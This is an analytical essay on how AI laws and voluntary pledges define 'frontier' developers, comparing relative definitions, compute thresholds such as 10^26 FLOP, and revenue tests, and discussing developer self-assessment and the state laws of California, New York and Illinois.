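# Who counts as a frontier AI developer: relative definitions, fixed thresholds and mistaken self-assessment

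## What frontier status means and who decides it

Frontier status classifies an AI model, or the company that develops it, as one of the most advanced, so that stricter safety duties apply. Governments and AI companies began using the category in voluntary pledges in 2023, and lawmakers in Europe and several American states have since written versions of it into law. Under most of these pledges and laws, the developer makes the first judgment about whether its own model meets the definition and the duties apply.

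Mistral AI, a French developer, is one company that must decide whether its models count as frontier. It and fifteen other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised that before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and handle severe risks from their models. But the commitments concern "frontier AI models or systems only", and a model must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" to count as frontier.

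METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An undated version lists Mistral among six signatories that had not yet published a framework. Such a signatory may simply be late, or it may have concluded that none of its models match the best ones, in which case it could read the pledge as binding it to very little. Not everyone would accept that conclusion for Mistral. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists Mistral Large 3 among seven frontier models, but it does not give the test behind the list.

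Publishing a framework also doesn't track frontier status very well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published frameworks. Five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) have a model on Sexton's list. The other seven, including Naver, G42 and Cohere, do not. Mistral and DeepSeek are on Sexton's list but not METR's.

### What depends on the answer

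Under the Seoul commitments, a signatory with a frontier model has to assess the model's risks before deployment and say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard can keep the risk below that level, the signatory has promised not to develop or deploy the model. So whether a company believes it is at the frontier can determine whether it releases a model on schedule, delays it or never releases it.

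The American state laws add reporting requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports on their models and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Such incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to someone's injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review.

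Bot Mutiny points out that neither the New York statute nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. Each developer therefore has to work out for itself whether to register by January 1. On November 17, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). California takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. But the paper counts the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions California faces as it implements the law.

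### Compute, benchmarks and safety frameworks

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The figure 10^26 FLOP recurs in American rules. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it afterwards. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes the drawback that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can build very capable models with fewer operations, and a fixed FLOP threshold starts to miss models that its drafters would have wanted to cover.

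Benchmarks measure capability more directly. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, scored 76.6% on a mathematics benchmark called MATH. Developers usually cannot run these tests until they have trained the model, so benchmarks are poorly suited to rules about training itself. Good benchmarks for general-purpose models are also hard to build.

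A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers safeguards once a model has it, such as being able to help someone without technical training make a chemical weapon. Unlike a benchmark score, it describes the danger directly, and testers then have to find tasks that would reveal it. Safety frameworks are mostly built around such thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards, and sets out procedures for detecting when a model reaches one. METR (2025) lists other common elements, including security for model weights and conditions for halting a deployment.

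Publishing a framework doesn't necessarily constrain a developer much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Publishing a framework may therefore be the lightest duty that comes with frontier status.

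### Four questions for any definition

Every definition of the frontier has to specify what to measure, what standard to measure it against, who measures it, and what applies when the answer is uncertain.

Drafters usually measure compute and capability, but *Legal Considerations* also discusses risk itself, the number of users a model has, and how well regulators understand it. Regulators' understanding has a precedent as a criterion in American chemicals law, which treats any substance missing from a government inventory as new and restricts its manufacture. A similar rule for AI would let models drop out of the frontier category as regulators became familiar with them. New York and California add company revenue, which is unrelated to the model but helps identify which developers can afford to comply.

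Definitions of frontier status can be relative or fixed. A relative definition compares a model or developer with the most advanced others at the time, so a developer's status can change because of what a rival does. A fixed threshold is a stated level that stays the same as rivals progress.

The common starting point is for developers to judge their own status (self-assessment), and the main alternative is for a public authority to decide it (designation). The two can overlap. California's legislature has told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the legal definitions every year. One criterion quoted on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page is that the definitions should aim to be "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Another is whether a developer can tell, before it begins training, that the law will cover it.

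Drafters often neglect uncertainty about whom a rule covers. *Legal Considerations* warns that an unsure company may comply more than it needs to, or break the rule unintentionally and face a penalty. One remedy is a rebuttable presumption, which the European Union uses. It automatically puts a model in the regulated class unless the developer shows that the model does not belong there.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* answers all four questions. It is a template for developers who believe they are substantially behind the frontier. The developer measures its models' benchmark scores on general ability and on warning signs in areas such as biology and hacking. The standard is a set of scores below those of the best models of early 2024, and well below them for the warning signs, so it is relative in origin but fixed once written down. The developer runs the tests and reports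 the results to an outside auditor every three to six months. To allow for uncertainty, it sets the threshold scores low, and stricter measures begin as soon as a model reaches any one of them. However, METR leaves the score column blank for each developer to fill in, and setting the scores too high could undo the framework's other precautions.

### The definitions of 2023 and 2024

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) lists seven signatories to the voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The full text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington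 think tank, observed that a new system that only equalled GPT-4 therefore fell outside the commitments.

A second round followed in September 2023 with a different test. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) apply to a model only if it is more powerful overall than the best one the signing company has built so far. A company can check that without knowing anything about its rivals, but the test no longer identifies which models are at the frontier. It includes a weak developer's improvement on its own weak model and excludes a leading developer's new model if it falls slightly below that developer's best.

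In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on powerful models. It described dangerous abilities in broad terms and, until officials could write something more detailed, covered any model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations* says the most capable models when it was written had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the general threshold started as a guess about where the frontier would be next. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have kept the 10^26 threshold.

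For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government again defined frontier models by comparison, as those that match or exceed the capabilities "present in today's most advanced models". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a definition by relative capability. The Seoul summit text kept the wording almost intact six months later but dropped "today's", which removed some doubt about whether the comparison was frozen in 2023. The text still does not name a benchmark, say how close counts as a match, or specify whether a developer qualifies if its model equals the leaders at programming but trails them in biology.

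The same model can count as frontier under one definition and not under another. Suppose that in autumn 2023 a developer finished a model exactly as capable as GPT-4, its own best so far, using 2 × 10^25 operations. Regardless of which commitments the developer had signed, the July test excludes this model because it does not beat the frontier, while the September test includes it because it beats the developer's earlier models. The executive order's compute threshold excludes it because it falls well short of 10^26 operations, but the Bletchley wording includes it.

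### Honest error and false report

A developer overestimates its position when it believes its model is among the most advanced but a fair comparison would show otherwise. It then takes on testing and delays that the rule's drafters intended for developers with more advanced models.

A developer can also wrongly think it is behind, apply the lighter measures, and release a model with a dangerous ability that it never looked for. Poor testing can cause this mistake, because a model can score badly when testers give it clumsy instructions or no tools. For this reason, METR's template includes instructions to try several scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and to read the transcripts for simple failures. Under a relative definition, a developer can also make this mistake by measuring its own model correctly but being wrong about everyone else's.

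Knowing misreporting differs from mistaken self-assessment because the developer knows the right answer and gives another. Like a mistake, it can go in either direction. A company might falsely claim to be at the frontier to impress investors, or falsely deny it to escape the duties that come with frontier status. Outsiders see the same public statement whether the company is lying or mistaken, so an investigator would need internal evidence, such as compute logs, unpublished test results and staff messages, to tell which.

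### The competing views

Ravindran and colleagues report that some critics reject the category of "frontier AI" as hype, saying the label draws attention away from harms AI already causes and toward hypothetical ones. People who accept the category disagree about how to draw the line and who should apply it.

Supporters of a relative definition want the boundary to move as the best models improve. Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues for a moving legal definition in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and warns that a definition that is too broad would burden relatively benign models. Supporters of fixed thresholds prefer a stated level of compute, capability or revenue, which a developer can check itself against without knowing what its rivals have built.

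Others would take the decision away from the developer. Sexton wants the US federal government to have the power to designate models by their capabilities, with advice from its own testing centre, and to change the threshold as models advance. Another position, which comes from developers' own safety policies, including Anthropic's, is that some safety promises should be competitor-contingent, meaning that their content depends on what rival developers have built or how well they protect it. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already create. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a developer that withholds its own model may prevent very little harm.

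## The case for defining the frontier relative to other models

Supporters of a relative definition usually begin by arguing that nobody can fully predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it, and that some abilities are discovered only after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that outside auditors inspect leading AI companies, argues that the most capable systems are, all else equal, the least well understood, because they are new. If strict duties exist mainly to deal with surprises, they should apply to the models most likely to cause surprises, which are those more capable than any that people have already used and tested.

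*Legal Considerations*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, describes how a legislature could write this idea into law. A definition could include an "epistemic element" that sorts models by how well regulators understand them. The American chemicals law works this way, treating unlisted substances as new. A listed chemical may be very dangerous, but officials are familiar with it. A similar definition for AI would let a regulator apply one set of rules to "unknown unknowns" and another to familiar risks.

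Nobody can directly measure how well a regulator understands a model. *Legal Considerations* expects such a law to need either a proxy or an official procedure for sorting models. Closeness to the best existing models is a natural proxy, since developers publish benchmark scores, but it's a rough one. Outside testers may spend months on a leading model and no time on a smaller company's unusual model ranked a few places lower.

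The second argument is that a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation points out that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to cross the Biden administration's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and that forecasters expect a couple of hundred models above it by 2030. Maldonado calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk. She also thinks it undermines the regime for its original targets, because rules meant to be exceptional would apply to every large model.

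Supporters of a relative definition argue that governments are bad at keeping a fixed threshold up to date by raising it. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of American export controls, which in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". Today, an American agency that wants to change a regulatory definition generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which can take months or years. Courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so companies can challenge an updated threshold more easily unless Congress has clearly authorised it.

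The European Union's experience is similar so far. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and member governments had urged the Commission to do so, but that it had not committed to a change. A relative definition avoids this delay because the line moves whenever someone releases a better model.

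But this argument doesn't fully support Maldonado's own proposal. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to write a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The definition would still change only when officials revised it, as with the supercomputers. Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act comes closer to an automatic comparison because it defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models.

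### Three working versions

A relative definition needs a limit on how far a model can trail the leader and still count as frontier. Two existing definitions measure that gap in time, and one measures it in compute.

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that AI companies set up in 2023 and fund through membership fees. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

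Suppose that developer A releases the best model in the world in January 2026, developer B releases a slightly better one in March, and developer C releases one weaker than both in June. C's model still counts as frontier if it beats every model that was in wide use by June 2025. Without anyone amending the definition, C's model loses that status in January 2027, when A's has been in wide use for a year, and A's loses it in March 2027, when B's has been in wide use for a year.

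The Frontier Model Forum deliberately made its test broader than a strict "current state of the art" rule so that more companies would qualify, because the definition exists to decide who can join. One of the membership criteria in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) is that a firm must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. An applicant therefore has to prove that it belongs in the category, whereas a company facing a law that imposes duties would want to show that it doesn't. The Forum's wording has not been tested against companies with that interest.

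Brundage and colleagues use a test similar to the Forum's. They count any general-purpose model or system that scores "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across a wide range of general benchmarks. They see the inclusion of systems as the main difference, since a model with good software around it can do more than the model alone. The tests also treat ties slightly differently. A model that exactly equals the best model of a year ago passes their test because it is a year behind, but fails the Forum's because it doesn't outperform that model. The Forum also measures the year from when a model is widely deployed, whereas "state-of-the-art" could include a model that a company uses only internally.

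Brundage and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this approach, including that a fixed time lag covers many models when progress is fast, because last year's best model is easy to beat, and few when progress is slow. If progress stopped for more than a year, the Forum's category would shrink to the single best model, or to nothing if two models tied for best, although the leading models would be just as dangerous as before. Brundage and colleagues defend the 12-month figure mainly as a way to keep research and policy discussions focused on what systems can do, and concede that compute and revenue thresholds are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also say that any version written into an auditing requirement should be open to change.

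Kumar and Manning (2025) introduced the compute version in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, calling it a "frontier-connected threshold". For example, a regulator might look up the largest training run to date at the start of each quarter. The rule would then cover any model trained that quarter with at least a tenth as much compute. Because a factor of ten is one order of magnitude, the rule is usually described as "within one order of magnitude of the largest training run".

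A threshold set at one-tenth of the record training run can rise suddenly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26. If the record passed from Gemini to Grok 3, the threshold would rise about ninefold, from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25, would have been well inside the category before Grok 3 came out and outside it in the following quarter. xAI's decision to spend heavily on a single run would have released competitors such as OpenAI from the rule without their doing anything differently.

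### How many models each rule would catch

Kumar and Manning wrote their paper to find out how many models the different thresholds would cover. They started with 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They then projected the total compute that the world would devote to AI, assuming it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. That rate is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4) and the historical trend in the database (6.3), with the forecast weighted three times as heavily.

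Next they assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models and to experiments. They divided the training share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They also assumed that the largest model of each year would use between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. They then drew models at random until the compute budget ran out and counted how many exceeded each threshold, repeating this 1,000 times to get a range.

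The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). The frontier-connected rule gives a median of 14 to 16 models in every year from 2025 to 2028. The difference between 165 models and about 15 looks like a decisive argument for the relative rule.

But the counts for fixed thresholds include every model that has ever crossed the threshold, while the relative count covers only a single year's new models. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives a rough like-for-like comparison.

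| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

On this basis, the relative rule covers about a third as many new models in 2028 as the EU's threshold does, and just under half as many as the American threshold. In 2025 it covers twice as many as the American threshold. For a regulator who mostly examines new models, the relative rule's advantage grows but is only a factor of two or three by 2028. The cumulative count matters more if duties continue for as long as a model stays in use.

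The stability of the relative count also deserves some suspicion, because it comes almost directly from the assumptions. Call the year's training compute C and the largest model's share of it s. About 0.9C goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, which itself uses sC. If the average model in that band is a fraction f of the largest, the number of models is roughly

0.9C ÷ (f × sC) = 0.9 ÷ (f × s).

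The total, C, cancels out, so AI growth doesn't change the count as long as the shares stay the same. If s is about 16%, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale, and f is about 40%, the count is 14 models. It falls to 4 or 5 if the largest run takes half of all training compute, and rises to 45 if that run takes a twentieth. So the size of the regulated group depends on how concentrated the industry is, and a relative rule doesn't protect a regulator from growth in the number of serious competitors.

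Past counts have varied. Kumar and Manning found 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. For 2024, when no released model in their data exceeded the previous year's record, their method gives 31, about double the later forecast. The full forecast range for 2028 is 7 to 35. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a separate projection and doesn't assume a constant number. Its median scenario has 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, with the number growing by 11% a year, and its extreme scenarios have 3 and 56. Both projections support the claim that a relative rule covers far fewer models than a fixed threshold that nobody updates.

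The fixed-threshold forecasts have held up reasonably well so far. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from around the middle of that year, already had 33 such models and 22 more that might be above the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast 51 to 119 models above 10^25 and 12 to 38 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's list stops too early to test those numbers, but other evidence is consistent with them. Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, complained on November 30 that a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 was about 100 times below leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts those models at roughly 10^27. Kumar and Manning's median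 forecast was two models above that level by now.

If 10^27 is about right, the factor-of-ten rule currently puts the line at 10^26, the same threshold California and New York use. A relative compute rule and the American fixed threshold would therefore cover much the same new models today, but they will cover increasingly different ones as training runs grow.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a model's dangerous ability remains dangerous after rivals surpass the model. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when it may be far behind the leaders and outside every relative definition. New developers will also keep reaching that level, each too far behind the frontier for the strict rules to apply.

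Supporters can reply that the epistemic argument was never meant to cover everything dangerous. They can say that by 2028 people will understand that ability, and governments can regulate it with a specific rule, just as they restrict known poisons without calling them new chemicals. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors who examine the leading systems learn things that help weaker developers when they later face the same risks. This is a decent answer if somebody writes the specific rule. Where the only AI safety law in force applies to frontier models, a model that leaves that category is no longer covered by any AI safety law. The argument that slow legislatures need a self-adjusting definition is also hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on them to pass a second law on time.

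Another reply is that an old model adds little danger once better ones are available to everyone, but that depends on whether the better ones have safeguards. If every leading developer blocks help with chemical weapons and a trailing developer doesn't, a criminal will choose the trailing developer's model.

A relative definition can also miss models that are dangerous in one area but mediocre overall. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their own test, which uses general benchmarks, has this problem, and give the example of a system trained on unusual data. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, with any one being enough to qualify. The Forum's wording partly addresses the problem by allowing tests of high-risk capabilities as an alternative to ordinary benchmarks, but it still covers only general-purpose models.

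Another problem is that a definition covering only models that *exceed* the best ones leaves out their equals. The White House commitments of July 2023 already had this problem. Two companies with equally powerful models could each conclude that neither is at the frontier. A company that always released its models just below the leader's level would never be covered, however dangerous those models became. This drafting fault is easy to fix. The Seoul commitments use the wording "match or exceed", as Ravindran and colleagues note. A 12-month lag fixes the problem more thoroughly, because a model that equals today's best will normally beat last year's.

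To apply a relative test, a developer also needs facts about its rivals, and it may not have them. Compute is the hardest to find out, because many companies don't publish it. Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Anthropic, for example, knows how much compute it used to train Claude Sonnet 4, but it would have to guess how much xAI used for Grok 3. Sonnet 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would be just above the threshold based on Grok 3's compute, and an error of a factor of 2.2 in either estimate could put it below.

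Supporters have a good reply here too, because they can choose a version that requires less information. Under the factor-of-ten rule, a developer needs only one outside number, the size of the largest training run. A regulator could collect it in confidence and publish the resulting threshold every quarter. The 12-month tests are better still, because the models that will set the standard a year from now are already in wide use, so a developer can buy access to them and test them before it starts training. It still has to choose benchmarks, since neither the Forum nor Brundage and colleagues name any, and a company that wants a particular answer can probably find benchmarks that produce it. The evidence is mixed on whether developers who are trying to be honest get the comparison right, and it needs its own discussion.

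### Meta abandons a purely relative test

Meta used the narrowest kind of relative definition and later gave it up. Its first safety framework, from February 2025, covered only models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the change log in the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 7, 2026. Read literally, the old wording allowed Meta to build a model as capable as the best in the world without applying the framework to it.

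The change log describes the replacement as "two criteria for determining Frontier status", and a model now counts as frontier if it meets either one. The first covers capability in the areas where Meta sees a risk of catastrophe, which are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A model qualifies if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in any of these areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also qualifies if it is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards. The second criterion is "a Compute Threshold of at least 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

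The log contains no explanation for the change, but the new wording deals with most of the objections above. Comparing models area by area picks up one that is mediocre in general but unusually good at hacking. Because of the clause about models that Meta has already judged dangerous, later models at the same level count no matter how far rivals have advanced. Meta can check the compute figure from its own records. The California and New York laws use the same figure, which may be why Meta chose it.

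The new version kept the phrase "the most advanced models", but the phrase is now almost redundant. The most advanced models in any area are at least as capable as Meta's own, so a new model that beats them also beats everything Meta has built, and would count for that reason alone. Meta can therefore decide whether its framework applies without knowing what any rival has built. It still looks at competitors when it assesses a model's risks, by choosing a "reference class" of comparable models inside and outside the company and tracking the new model against it during development.

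## The case for fixed thresholds of compute, capability or company size

The main attraction of a fixed threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in the American state laws, is that a developer can compare its own training logs with a published number without needing to know about its competitors. It can usually make the comparison before training starts, because it has to plan the computing budget for a large run in advance.

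A fixed threshold also stays the same when rivals advance. Under the factor-of-ten rule, by contrast, Grok 3 would have exempted new models on the scale of GPT-4o from the strict duties. If the duties exist because such a model might help someone make a weapon, that is a bad result, since xAI's spending does not make OpenAI's model safer.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute as the measure. It argues that training compute tracks capability, is easy to calculate and is hard to reduce without making the model weaker. Cloud companies and other outsiders can verify it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also excludes most small developers.

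Heim and Koessler don't think compute measures risk well, and they would use it only as a first filter. A developer that crosses the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test its model, and the test results would determine the safeguards. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has only had to do some extra testing and paperwork, but the filter may miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, which might then never be tested.

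### Counting to 10^26

For a standard language model, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number it uses.

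By the formula, training a model with 750 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the American threshold. If the developer then uses 0.6 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, the total rises to 9.6 × 10^25. If it also used a model of the same size to write 5 trillion of the training tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 0.75 × 10^25 and brings the total to 1.035 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

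People disagree about which of these totals is right. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training run (pre-training), which gives 9.0 × 10^25. They argue that research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to that compute, or 14% in the largest case they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and each would have to recount. California, New York and Illinois include later training, which gives 9.6 × 10^25. A recital in the EU's AI Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data, so the developer in this example would need legal advice on whether its model is a frontier model.

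A developer can also count operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 such chip-weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

The two methods can give different totals. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add two operations per parameter per token. A count based on chip usage would then put the initial run in the example at 1.2 × 10^26 operations instead of 9.0 × 10^25. The state definitions don't specify whether repeated calculations count.

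Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists, but they think the details hardly matter while the compute used in large runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a discrepancy of a third equals about two and a half months of growth. The ambiguity therefore makes little difference to how many models a law covers over several years, though it could matter a lot to a company whose model exceeds the threshold under one method but not another.

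### The California, New York and Illinois laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, built for general use and adaptable to many tasks, so an enormous model that only forecasts the weather would presumably not qualify. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a foundation model for which it intends to use that much compute. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

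Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU's rules, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

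New York's original RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this change as narrowing the group subject to the additional duties.

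As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue tests as California's law. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of running the regulator. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file, and requires the regulator to publish a list of the companies that have filed. Outsiders will be able to see that a company is missing from the list, but not whether it fell below the compute threshold, fell below the revenue threshold or didn't file.

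Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text as one chamber passed it), uses the same two tests. Its auditors get access to whatever they reasonably need, but they check the compliance of companies that already count as large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly places itself below the thresholds never hires an auditor who could correct the mistake.

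New York's act and the engrossed Illinois bill use the revenue test to limit their fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones to large developers. A smaller company whose frontier model meets the compute test must still produce a transparency report and report safety incidents, but it doesn't face those fines if it fails to do so.

It is unclear whether a company that modifies another company's model counts as a frontier developer. Suppose a startup fine-tunes an open model whose original developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train it. The compute definition includes the "original training run", which suggests that the startup's version is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests counting only the startup's own operations, probably a tiny fraction of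 the threshold.

All three states expect the definitions to need revision. California's Department of Technology must make the first of its yearly recommendations by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether "frontier model" still covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so the fixed number is a stand-in for a relative idea. The department should also aim for simple tests and match any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. The legislature would have to enact any changes it recommends. The New York and Illinois regulators will include any recommended changes in yearly reports, the first due in 2028 and 2029.

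### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that frontier rules should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models. California's law shows the appeal of this idea, because it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, handle incidents, and manage the risk that a model will escape oversight during internal use. These practices involve the whole organisation, so it would be strange to require them for one model but not for a slightly smaller one at the same company.

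Company size is also easy to check. Businesses already have to keep accounts, and measuring revenue avoids questions that arise in measuring training compute, such as whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A company usually knows by early January whether its revenue passed $500 million in the previous year.

One objection to a company-size threshold is that a small company can build a dangerous model. The California Legislature conceded this in its bill's findings. It wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but found that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this might require another law.

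Revenue measures what a company sells, which may not reflect what it can build. Suppose a startup raises $3 billion from investors, has no product, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It would be a frontier developer in all three states but a large one in none, so it would need no framework or audit. Using the previous year's revenue also causes a delay. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would become a large developer only in January 2028. Under the rule on affiliates, a small laboratory controlled by a big parent company must count the parent's revenue, but a minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor controls the laboratory.

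Supporters can answer that truly small companies don't train models with 10^26 operations, since doing so cost more than $100 million when *Legal Considerations* appeared. A test of spending on AI research would also cover the rich startup that a revenue test misses. I think this is a good answer for companies that train large models from scratch, but a much weaker one for companies that reach the same capability cheaply. A size test seems better suited to deciding who can afford expensive duties than whose models are dangerous.

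### How a compute threshold drifts

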